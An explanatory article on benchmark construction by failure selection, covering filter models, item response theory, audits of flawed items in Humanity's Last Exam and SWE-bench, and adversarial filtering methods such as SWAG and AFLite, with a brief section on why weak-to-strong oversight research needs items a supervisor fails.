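# Defining difficulty by what a weaker model fails at, and what this means for overseeing AI

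## What it means to call a question hard because a model fails it

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. Each question comes with an answer key or, for programming tasks, a set of automatic tests, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. To build some benchmarks, researchers run one or more existing models on a larger pool of questions and keep only those the models get wrong, so in practice a question counts as hard because those models fail it. People who train models often choose practice problems in a similar way, and so do some researchers who study how humans might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

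Calling a question hard because a model fails it is a workable definition of difficulty, but it depends on the model, and a model can fail a question for reasons that have little to do with how demanding the question is.

### The rule and the choices inside it

Call one question, problem or task, together with its key or tests, an *item*, and write x for it. The model whose failures decide what stays is the *filter model*, w. Its *pass rate* on x, written p_w(x), is the share of its attempts at x that the grader marks correct. The rule is then:

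keep x if p_w(x) ≤ t

where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. The surviving items form the *failure-selected set*. Someone then trains or tests another model on that set, the *target model*, which is usually stronger than the filter model.

Calling a question hard because a model fails it leaves some awkward decisions open, including which model to use as the filter. For one part of its benchmark of factual accuracy, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) kept only questions that none of five open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) answered correctly. It used open-weight models to keep the selection separate from the proprietary models it was meant to evaluate. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) started with 599 candidate tasks, but leading models scored too high on them. It kept the groups of tasks on which three of those models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, did worst.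 Other filter models could have produced a different benchmark in either case.

The number of attempts matters because language models choose their words partly at random, so they can solve an item on one try and miss it on the next. Suppose the filter model solves an item 30% of the time. It will fail a single attempt 70% of the time, but it will fail eight in a row only about 6% of the time (0.7 to the eighth power). A builder who runs the model once will keep most such items, while one who requires eight straight failures will drop nearly all of them. Running the model once will also keep, by chance, about a tenth of the items that it solves nine times out of ten.

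The choice of threshold can greatly change the size of the set. *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark for models that take images as well as text, ran four models on 2,200 candidate questions and kept the 1,013 that at most half of the models answered correctly. Of these, 610 had been solved by two models and 147 by none, so keeping only the questions that no model solved would have left a set about one seventh as large. *APEX-Accounting* has no fixed threshold. It ranked groups of tasks and took the bottom of the ranking.

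Strictly, p_w(x) measures agreement with the answer key, and keys can be wrong, as the expert audits in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) illustrate. A *flawed item* is one whose key is wrong, whose wording is ambiguous or whose tests reject correct answers, so a model can answer it correctly and still be marked wrong.

### Other meanings of "hard"

Educational testing has long measured an item's difficulty by the share of people who get it wrong. This is the same kind of rule as the one above, with test-takers in place of the filter model. The result also depends on who takes the test, so a question that most twelve-year-olds fail may be easy for adults.

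Other measures try to avoid counting failures. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) uses six human measures, including the school grade at which people can usually answer a question, an expert's rating, and the number of reasoning steps in a worked solution. It also uses the length of the question and of the answer. Length is easy to count but is a rougher guide to difficulty, since a long question may give the solver more help.

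Expert time is another possible measure of difficulty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a software task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's "50% time horizon" as the length of task, in human time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. On its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that this number describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works on it. Using human time this way assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models, and by a predictable amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, treat the relationship between human time and difficulty for models as something to estimate from the data.

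*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) uses a human measure of difficulty for chess puzzles and a model-based one for language tasks. The chess measure is a good one. The website Lichess treats each attempt at a puzzle as a game between the person and the puzzle, and gives both a rating that rises with a win and falls with a loss. Burns and colleagues caution that a puzzle easy for people may still be hard for a model, and the reverse. For language tasks they had no such ratings, so they defined an item's difficulty as the size of the smallest model that *consistently* gets it right. This is failure selection with several filter models of increasing size instead of one. If four models of increasing size attempt an item and only the second fails, the item gets the difficulty of the third model, because the smallest model's success did not hold up at the next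 size.

So anyone who calls a question hard needs to specify for whom. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) has a table of earlier studies with a column headed "Difficult for whom?" Some of the entries are "Human", some are "LLM" (large language model), and some are both.

### Putting items and solvers on one scale

A raw failure rate has an obvious weakness. As Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, difficulty should depend on how capable the failing models are as well as on how many of them fail. *Item response theory* (IRT), a family of statistical methods from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the ability of the solvers and the difficulty of the items together. The input is a table of right and wrong answers, with a row for each solver and a column for each item.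 The simplest version is the one-parameter model, or Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them. When they are equal, that chance is 50%.

A model of ability 0 solves an item of difficulty 1 with probability 1/(1 + e), about 27%, and a model of ability 3 solves it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), about 88%. A builder who tests this item only on models like the first will record a failure rate of 73%, while a builder who tests it only on models like the second will record 12%. IRT can assign the item a difficulty of 1 in both cases, provided the two groups of models have answered enough other items in common to place them on one scale. Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Something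 Hard(er)?*, fit this IRT model to the answers of thousands of language models.

The formula also makes clear what would have to be true for a single filter model to be enough. Turn it round and it reads:

difficulty = ability − ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the filter model's true pass rate. With ability 0 and p = 0.27, difficulty comes out at 1 again. If real models obeyed this equation, ranking items by one model's pass rate would rank them correctly for every model, and selecting by failure would be a cheap way of taking the top of the difficulty scale. It would still say nothing about the order of items that the filter model never solves, because at p = 0 the equation gives an infinite difficulty for all of them.

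The Rasch model gives each item one difficulty, the same for every solver, but real AI models need not fit this assumption. A model can have a *blind spot*, which is an item it fails although other models of similar ability, or most people, succeed. The Rasch model cannot represent this. It also has no separate term for errors in the answer key, so if capable solvers keep "missing" an item because the key is wrong, the fitted model will rate that item as very difficult.

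### One-sided and two-sided filters

The basic rule is a *one-sided filter*, which requires only that some model or person fail the item. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, describe a broad family of such methods as adversarial filtering, in which a builder collects candidate examples and keeps those that one or more models get wrong. They acknowledge the appeal of being able to keep producing tests that challenge current systems. But a question with no correct answer, or with the wrong answer in the key, easily passes a one-sided filter.

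A *two-sided filter* adds a second condition, that someone qualified succeeds:

keep x if p_w(x) ≤ t and p_e(x) ≥ s

Here e is an expert or a much stronger model, and s is a second threshold. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) build an experimental design on this idea in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They look for tasks on which human specialists succeed but unaided non-specialists and current AI systems fail. The design follows a proposal by Cotra called *sandwiching*, so named because the model's capability lies between that of the non-specialists and that of the specialists. The specialists' success is the evidence that the task can be done.

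The second condition is expensive because someone qualified has to attempt every surviving item. It also discards sound items that the available experts can't solve, which may be the most interesting ones for testing the strongest models. Many benchmark builders settle for a less demanding check. *ARCH-B* treated questions that all four models missed as potentially difficult, ambiguous or invalid, and had people review them. Such review catches some flaws, but it is weaker evidence than an expert reaching the answer without having seen the key.

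### Why people select by failure

The most common reason for defining difficulty this way is that older tests stop being useful for comparing the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark *saturated* when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score observed on it. Near that score, there is little left to measure. Bowman and Dahl point out that going from 98% to 98.1% correct removes the same fraction of a model's errors, 5%, as going from 80% to 81%. On a test of 1,000 questions, though, the first improvement is one extra correct answer and the second is ten. Dropping the questions that every model solves lowers scores to a range where differences are visible. Newer tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, screened submissions against leading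 models for this purpose.

Researchers can also test a model on thousands of items without having to recruit, pay or wait for human test-takers. Kordi and colleagues note that relying on human judgement limits how many items researchers can rate and how finely. Trainers also often pick problems by pass rate, because a model learns little from a problem it already solves every time.

### Why oversight research needs items that a supervisor gets wrong

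*Scalable oversight* refers to the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot reliably do or check unaided, and to the methods for doing so. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably tell whether such code is safe to run. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers two responses. One is to improve the supervision, for instance by breaking a task into parts that are easier to judge. The other is to train the model on tasks where supervision is good and hope that what it learns carries over to tasks where it is not.

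*Easy-to-hard generalization* occurs when training a model on easy items improves its performance on hard ones. It matters because people can label easy items cheaply and correctly. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) discusses it as a way to get truthful answers from models on tasks beyond human ability.

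*Weak-to-strong generalization* starts from bad labels instead of easy items. A weak model labels a set of items, mistakes included, and a strong model trains on those labels. If the strong model ends up more accurate than the labels it learned from, it has generalized from weak to strong. In this setup, as Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains, the weak model stands in for humans and the strong model for a future system that knows more than they do. The usual score is the *performance gap recovered*:

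(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 80% after training on correct labels but 70% after training on the weak model's labels, the gap recovered is one half.

An experiment like this needs items that the supervisor gets wrong. If the weak model labelled everything correctly, its labels would match the answer key, and nobody could tell a strong model that copies its supervisor from one that does better. The experimenter also needs the right answers to count the supervisor's mistakes, although no answer key would exist for real tasks beyond human ability. Researchers therefore tend to choose questions with known answers that a weaker model fails.

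The analogy is imperfect because a failed item shows that the weak model did not produce the right answer, while the worry in oversight is that the supervisor cannot *judge* an answer. People can often recognise a good solution that they could not have found. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) distinguishes solving from judging when it describes the difficult case as a task "too hard for the supervisor to solve or judge".

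### A worked example

Suppose a builder has a pool of 1,000 questions, of which 950 are sound and 50 are flawed. The filter model attempts each question once. It solves 855 of the sound questions, which is 90% of them, and misses the other 95. On the flawed questions its answers never match the key. (A real model would sometimes match a faulty key, by luck or by making the same mistake. The example ignores this.)

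A one-sided filter keeps all 145 questions that the model got wrong, of which 95 are sound and 50 are flawed. Some of the 95 are beyond the model, some may fall in its blind spots, and some it missed through slips that it would correct on a second attempt. The filter records all 145 as failures, so a researcher who used this model as a stand-in for a human overseer would have 145 questions that the overseer apparently cannot handle.

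## What ends up in a set of failed questions

In the worked example, flawed questions made up 5% of the pool but 34% of the questions that the filter model failed (50 of 145). An increase this large can happen under ordinary conditions. The number of flawed questions that end up in the failed set depends on how good the filter model is and how clean the pool was. Several teams have now audited well-known benchmarks closely enough to check the arithmetic.

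### Four reasons for a failure

Some failed questions require knowledge or reasoning that the model lacks. Other models of similar ability mostly fail them too, but a qualified person can still reach the answer in the key. These questions have the real difficulty that benchmark builders want.

Questions that a model fails because of a blind spot also end up in the set. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about a school that has to transport 4,422 students in buses with six seats each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that 4,422 divided by 6 is exactly 737, then added one more bus, reasoning that there can't be a fraction of a bus. Many models can also share a blind spot. Another question in the study was about someone who stirred coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Asked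 what got full of ink, most of the models chose the pen instead of the coffee.

A set of failed questions can include flawed questions, which the model may have answered correctly. It can also include questions that the model usually solves but happened to get wrong on the attempt that counted.

A failure can have more than one of these causes. When Vendrow and colleagues generated more problems like the one about buses, with prime numbers as answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the rounding mistake about 20% of the time, so a single failure on one of those problems is due partly to a blind spot and partly to chance.

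Each cause of failure takes a different extra check to identify. Running the same model again identifies most of the questions it failed by bad luck. Running other models reveals many of its blind spots, but not the ones they share. Neither check helps much with a wrong answer key, because capable models will keep giving answers that don't match it, so somebody has to check the question and its listed answer.

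### Why a stronger filter model leaves a dirtier set

Let e be the share of the pool that is flawed, and a the filter model's accuracy on the sound items. Assume for now that the filter model fails every flawed item. The flawed items that survive then make up a share e of the original pool, and the sound items that survive make up (1 − e)(1 − a). So:

flawed share among failures = e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

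Here is what the formula gives for a pool of 1,000 items, 50 of them flawed:

| Filter model's accuracy on sound items | Sound items kept | Flawed items kept | Flawed share of the kept set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 98% | 19 | 50 | 72% |

A stronger filter model solves more of the sound items and so removes them, while all 50 flawed items stay. If people keep a benchmark hard by filtering the same pool again with each new generation of models, flawed items make up a growing share of the questions that remain.

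The assumption that models fail every flawed item is too strong. Let f be the share of flawed items that the filter model actually fails. The formula becomes:

flawed share among failures = ef / (ef + (1 − e)(1 − a))

If 5% of all questions are flawed (e), and the model answers 90% of the sound ones correctly (a) and fails half of the flawed ones (f), then 21% of the questions it fails are flawed. That share would be 34% if it failed every flawed question. The failed set still has a higher share of flawed questions than the full set whenever the model is more likely to fail a flawed question than a sound one (f > 1 − a).

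The most direct test, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), looks at 66 image classification models and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Of all the images, 11.1% were mislabelled. Of the 1,892 images that all 66 models got wrong, 61% were mislabelled, excluding a few dozen whose labels the checkers could not settle. Each time a stricter filter halved the share of images kept, the proportion of those images that were mislabelled rose by a factor of about 1.4.

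If every mislabelled image survived every filter, halving the set would double the error rate. The factor of 1.4 means that about 70% of the mislabelled images survive each halving, compared with 50% of images overall. The simple formula therefore overstates the increase but gets its direction right. The increase also compounds quickly, so three halvings would raise an error rate of 11% to about 30%.

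Among the questions that vision-language models fail, the same relationship predicted the share with disputed answers to within 1.6 percentage points. It also affects finished benchmarks such as ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult images drawn from several collections. For 32% of the images that came from ImageNet, none of the accepted answers was correct.

### What re-checking older benchmarks found

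Vendrow and colleagues provide a second test, on text, this time using failure selection to find errors. They took fifteen older benchmarks on which leading models already scored very well and tried to produce "platinum" versions, clean enough that a perfect score should be possible. They gave the questions, or a random sample of them for the larger benchmarks, to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or missing information.

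Flawed questions caused more than half of the models' mistakes on 8 of the 14 benchmarks where the researchers could make the comparison. The share was about 90% on three sets of simple arithmetic problems and on HotpotQA, a reading-comprehension test, but only 5% on a set of high-school mathematics questions. It was zero on two sets of logic puzzles that a computer program had generated together with their answers. The researchers found no flawed items in those sets. When e is zero, the formula gives zero whatever the filter model's accuracy, so selecting questions by failure is much safer if the pool is clean enough.

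The simple formula can be far off, as it is for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Of the 300 questions in the sample, 27 were flawed. The models averaged 10.1 mistakes each before the clean-up and 5.2 after it, so the flawed questions accounted for only about five mistakes per model. If models had failed all 27, flawed questions would have caused about 84% of the mistakes, rather than the actual 48%.

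Models can pass a flawed question by guessing what its writer meant. One GSM8K problem starts with ten stalls of cows and later refers to twenty, but a model that guesses the intended number can still match the answer key. Vendrow and colleagues point out that their method misses any flawed question on which all the models agreed with the key. There are therefore probably more than 27 flawed questions, and the share of them that models fail is probably even lower.

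The clean-up also uncovered real failures, including the problem about buses and the sentence about the pen. Almost every model still made mistakes on most of the cleaned sets. Researchers had often attributed the last few percent of errors on these benchmarks to faulty answer keys and stopped looking, but these results suggest that the remaining errors on an old benchmark shouldn't be dismissed as noise.

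A question can also be harder than it should be even when its answer key is correct. *BenchMarker* (2026) checked multiple-choice questions against rules that teachers use for writing exams. On three question sets, questions that broke two or more rules were harder for models, as estimated with item response theory. A filter that selects questions a model fails will therefore tend to favour badly written questions too.

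*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* traced 63% of the error cases it examined to mistakes in the benchmarks. On two of the benchmarks, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, the bigger problem was grading that marked acceptable answers wrong. A grading fault affects the filter in the same way as a wrong answer key, but a person who checked only the question and its answer would miss it.

Errors can also pass from one benchmark to another. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses patterns in models' answers to flag suspect questions. It found mistakes from GSM8K repeated unchanged in later benchmarks that had borrowed its questions.

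### Bad luck and the retest

Luck can be detected in a different way, by giving the same model the test again. Suppose a model solves each of 500 items 90% of the time and each of another 500 items 10% of the time. If a builder runs it once and keeps the items it fails, the set will contain, on average, 50 of the easier items and 450 of the harder ones.

The model's recorded score on these 500 items is zero because the builder chose only items the model had failed. If the builder runs the same model again, unchanged, it will solve about 45 of the 50 easier items and 45 of the 450 harder ones, which is 90 out of 500, or 18%. Someone who didn't know how the set was built might compare the two scores and think the model had improved.

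Suppose instead that the builder keeps only items that the model fails four times in a row. An easier item has a one in ten thousand chance of surviving, so almost certainly none do. A harder item has about a 66% chance. The retest score falls to about 10%, which is the model's real pass rate on the harder items.

Repeated attempts largely solve the problem of luck, but they slightly increase the share of flawed items. If 5% of the pool in this example were flawed and the model always failed those items, they would make up about 10% of the set after one attempt and 14% after four, because the extra attempts would remove only sound items.

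A new model's score on a failure-selected set should therefore be compared with the score the filter model gets when rerun on that set, not with zero. The rerun takes little effort.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE, is probably the best-known benchmark built this way, and outsiders have examined it closely. Specialists from many fields wrote the questions and submitted them through a system that first tried them on several leading models (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model got it right, since that might have been a lucky guess. The organisers logged more than 70,000 submission attempts, and about 13,000 questions stumped the models and went on to human review. The final public set has 2,500 questions.

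Given those numbers, the quality of the set depended heavily on the review. If, for illustration, 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong answer key and the models never matched one, 3,500 of the 13,000 questions would be bad, or 27%. This is only a rough guide, because the attempts probably include several versions of some questions. The reviewers were experts, but they did not have to verify a question's full solution if doing so would take more than five minutes, which is very little time for a research-level chemistry question.

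Chance also affected which questions ended up in the set. Phan and colleagues found that the filter models scored low but above zero on the finished benchmark, and attributed this to randomness in the models' answers and guessing on multiple-choice questions.

FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI systems for scientific research, made the first prominent challenge to the answer key. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and estimated that published research showed about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers to be incorrect or misleading. It also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

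The organisers replied in a revised version of their paper. In their own reviews, experts disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of questions overall and on about 18% in a subset covering biology, chemistry and health. They argued that one reviewer is not enough for questions like these, because the deciding fact may be in an old paper that only one of several specialists knows. When they counted a question as disputed after a single reviewer's objection, the figure for that subset rose from 18% to 25%, not far from FutureHouse's estimate.

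That seems to explain much of the gap, which means the two sides disagree less than the headlines suggested. Even by the organisers' lower figure, experts reject the answer key on roughly one question in six or seven.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the written solution separately, and several models attempted each question eight times. A second group of experts then made the decisions. They passed 668 questions as sound and revised 1,143. They left the other 689 as uncertain, often because the team lacked the expertise to settle them.

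More than 27% of HLE is usable, because the 1,143 revisions include questions where the only fault was in the rationale, the written explanation that accompanies the answer. Graders don't use the rationale, so those faults never affected a score. A more serious fault is a wrong answer key, as in the medical question about a complete palsy of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network running through the brainstem. The correct answer was the midbrain, so a model that gave it would have been marked wrong.

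The change in scores gives a rough idea of how many faults affected the results. Zhai and colleagues tested leading models on the text-only questions before and after the revisions. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on questions whose wording or answer had changed, and by about 7 to 10 points on the full set for most models. The second gain is about a quarter of the first, which implies that about a quarter of the questions had changes that could affect the score. This is close to FutureHouse's estimate for two subjects, although it covers all subjects and leaves the uncertain questions unchanged.

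The models' ranking on the full set did not change. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first, rising from 40.4% to 48.2%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and Grok 4.1 stayed last. A benchmark can apparently mismeasure how much models know and still rank them correctly.

The gains may be overstated, partly because models helped with the repairs. In one step, the team gave a model the question, the existing key and earlier answers from other models, and asked it to produce a corrected solution. Experts made the final choice, and the team told the models to leave the answer empty if they were unsure. Still, if any repairs moved the key towards the answer that models tend to give, scores would rise even where the original key was right. The team also treated unanimous failure by strong models as a reason to recheck a question, so the questions that models failed may have been checked more thoroughly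 than the ones they passed.

Before the repairs, the models scored between 8% and 20% on the faulty questions, which puts f between 80% and 92%. On GSM8K, f was under 20%. The filter surely explains part of the difference, because the submission system had already rejected as too easy any question with a wrong key that matched the models' own answers.

It is harder to say how much of HLE's error rate comes from selecting by failure, because very hard questions are difficult to write and check however the builder chooses them. A useful comparison is FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems whose tiers are based on the level of mathematics involved, from undergraduate work up to research. In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the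 flags seemed valid. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that, a month later, 135 problems were corrected and 12 removed across all the tiers.

So e may be well above 5% for expert-written questions before any filtering. To separate the two effects in HLE, someone would have to audit the submissions that the models answered correctly, but these audits covered only questions in the finished set.

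### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

Programming benchmarks grade answers with automatic tests instead of an answer key like HLE's, and tests can have their own kinds of errors. SWE-bench uses problems that users reported in twelve open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the code from before the repair, and has to write a fix without seeing the tests that will grade it. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, three engineers to a task, and kept the 500 that seemed sound, which became SWE-bench Verified.

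By early 2026 the best models were solving about 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and progress had slowed. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%), even though the pool had been carefully cleaned.

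The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required some detail of the original programmer's solution. In one case, a user of the code-checking tool pylint asked for its diagrams to show Python's type hints. The programmer who originally fixed this wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, although the task description never mentions it. A model that solved the user's problem but gave its function a different name would fail before the tests started. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

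The 59.4% fault rate applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with. OpenAI did not audit the other tasks, so the 82 faulty ones it found, 16% of the benchmark, are a minimum.

Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain (2025) had reached a lower figure in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, written for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Of the 85 tasks that none of the top five leaderboard entries had solved, they checked 40 and judged 14 (35%) to be invalid. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was flawed, with the higher figure allowing for some flawed tasks among those that only one or two entries had solved.

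Both audits found a much higher rate of faults among the failed tasks than Brand and Denain estimated for the whole benchmark, as the formula predicts. The audits differ on how high the rate was. Brand and Denain deliberately applied a strict standard, so leniency probably doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI had more reviewers check each task, which gave them more chances to find each fault, and it audited a wider group of tasks, including some that o3 could sometimes solve. Calling a task flawed is a judgement, and an audit's result depends on who does it and how long they look.

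OpenAI also found that models can pass flawed items. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that the parameter was added in a later release of the software, which suggests that its training data included the release notes. A filter based on GPT-5.2 would have dropped this task as too easy, even though passing it depended more on memory than on programming skill.

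OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic review flagged 286 tasks. AI agents working with a researcher confirmed 200 (27% of the public tasks), and a separate group of engineers put the number at 249 (34%).

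This 30% is a share of the whole benchmark, so it is not an improvement on the 59.4% found among only the failed tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The nearest comparison is the finding that at least 16% of all tasks in Verified were broken, which makes SWE-Bench Pro look worse. The best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro by then. Since at least 27% of its tasks are broken, the top model must have passed some of the broken ones.

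Some of those passes were incomplete fixes that got through because the tests were too weak. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. An independent audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, posted online as *swe bench pro is even worse*, found weak tests to be the most common problem. One task was to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supplied an email address.

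Selecting by failure would remove many of the tasks with weak tests, because models pass them whether or not their code is right. It would keep tasks like another from the same audit, in which the original programmers accidentally made "is not one of" behave the same as "is one of". The tests contained the same mistake, so a model had to reproduce the bug to pass.

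## Removing questions automatically when a model gets them right

Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that a few already trained models had failed. An older kind of adversarial filtering trains the filter model on the benchmark's own items, so that it learns any patterns in them that reveal the answers. The builder then drops or rewrites the items that the model can answer from those patterns. Researchers developed this method mainly to remove questions that a model could answer without understanding them.

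### SWAG: swapping out easy wrong answers

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues introduced the method in *SWAG* (2018) to build a test of everyday common sense. Each of the test's 113,000 questions gives a caption from a video and the start of the next caption, and the model must choose the most likely of four endings. For example, if a woman on stage sits down at a piano, she probably sets her fingers on the keys next. The right answer is usually the video's real next caption.

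Good wrong answers are harder to get. People who write them fall into habits, such as favouring certain words or lengths, and a model can learn to spot those habits without reading the question. Zellers and colleagues had a language model write 1,023 endings for each question instead, and then chose among them as follows:

1. Assign each question nine of its machine-written endings.
2. Split the questions at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing. Train a classifier on the first part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
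3. In the second part, find the machine-written endings that the classifier scores below the real one. These are the easy ones.
4. For each question, replace two of the easy endings with unused ones that get higher scores.
5. Make a new random split and repeat until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.

The classifier was deliberately shallow, combining four small models that used features such as an ending's length, its common words and the probability a language model assigned to it. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to close to chance, so these stylistic features no longer revealed the real ending. Crowd workers then saw the real ending with five of the surviving machine-written ones, and the team removed any machine-written ending that the workers called gibberish or liked best.

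When the benchmark came out, people got 88% of the questions right and the best model got 59.2%. Zellers and colleagues warned that subtler patterns probably remained, because their filter had checked only style.

### AFLite: dropping predictable items

AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering) only deletes questions, so it works on any finished set, whereas SWAG's method needs a large supply of spare wrong answers. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) used AFLite on fill-in-the-blank questions about ordinary situations. In one, Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, and the model has to say which of them had less time to get ready for school. Crowd workers wrote the questions in pairs called twins, where changing one word ("less" to "more") reverses the answer. Of 77,000 questions, 53,000 passed a check by three other workers.

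The team used 6,000 of these to adapt RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to the task, and then discarded them. RoBERTa turned each remaining question into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text. In every round, AFLite trained 64 simple linear classifiers, each on the embeddings of 10,000 randomly chosen questions, and had each classifier predict the answers to the questions it had not trained on. That gives every question a *predictability score*:

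score = correct predictions / all predictions by classifiers that did not train on the question

AFLite then deleted the 500 questions with the highest scores, as long as they scored at least 0.75, and started again with what was left. It stopped once fewer than 500 questions qualified.

In a toy round with ten questions, A to J, ten classifiers each train on five of the questions and predict the answers to the other five, which makes 50 predictions. The rule is to delete at most two questions per round, and only those that score at least 0.75.

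| Question | Predictions | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 0.83 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| E | 5 | 3 | 0.60 |
| F | 6 | 3 | 0.50 |
| G | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| H | 5 | 2 | 0.40 |
| I | 6 | 2 | 0.33 |
| J | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |

The classifiers are right 30 times out of 50, or 60%. Four questions reach 0.75, but only A and B are removed. On the remaining eight, the classifiers are right 20 times out of 39, or 51%, which is about chance.

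New classifiers then train on the remaining eight questions. Suppose C was predictable only because it shared a pattern with A and B. Without those two, the classifiers can no longer learn the pattern, so C's score falls to 0.60 and AFLite keeps it. If D is now the only question at 0.75, AFLite deletes it and stops, leaving seven questions. A single pass with the same threshold would have deleted C as well.

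So the score measures how well a question's answer can be predicted from patterns in the *other* questions, which is narrower than what an ordinary filter model's pass rate measures. A question can be trivial for people and still score low because nothing else in the set resembles it.

WinoGrande ended up with 12,282 questions, about a quarter of those that went into the filter. People scored 94% and the best model 79.1%.

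### Evidence that filtering removes surface cues

The case for filtering is strongest where models can do well after seeing only part of the question. SNLI is a large collection of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa on the second sentence alone, which should make the task nearly impossible. It got 72% right, about twice what guessing would give. People who wrote contradictions had reused certain words, such as "sleeping", and RoBERTa had learned to associate those words with contradictions.

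After AFLite, RoBERTa's score fell to 48.5% when it saw only the second sentence, and from 92.6% to 62.6% when it saw both. The second drop doesn't prove much, since any filter that removes what a model gets right will lower that model's score. A better test is to train the model on the filtered data and test it on other datasets, which are less likely to contain the same cues.

Le Bras and colleagues did this with three training sets: all 550,000 SNLI pairs, the 182,000 that a milder run of AFLite kept, and a random 182,000. They tested the resulting models on several other collections, including HANS, whose sentence pairs share many words although the second sentence does not follow from the first. Some of the results, in percent correct:

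| Test | All pairs | Random subset | Filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, shared words | 88.4 | 56.6 | 94.1 |
| HANS, shared run of words | 28.2 | 19.6 | 46.3 |
| HANS, shared grammatical phrase | 21.7 | 13.8 | 38.5 |
| Stress tests, competence | 77.9 | 68.4 | 79.1 |
| NLI Diagnostics, world knowledge | 51.8 | 56.4 | 53.9 |

The gains on HANS are impressive for training on a third of the data, though the 38.5% varied a lot between training runs. On the other parts of the stress tests and diagnostics, the filtered subset scored within three points of the full data, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. The random subset did best on world knowledge. On Adversarial NLI, a test that people wrote to fool models, the filtered subset gained 6.6 points in the first round of questions, but only 0.8 and 2.7 in the next two.

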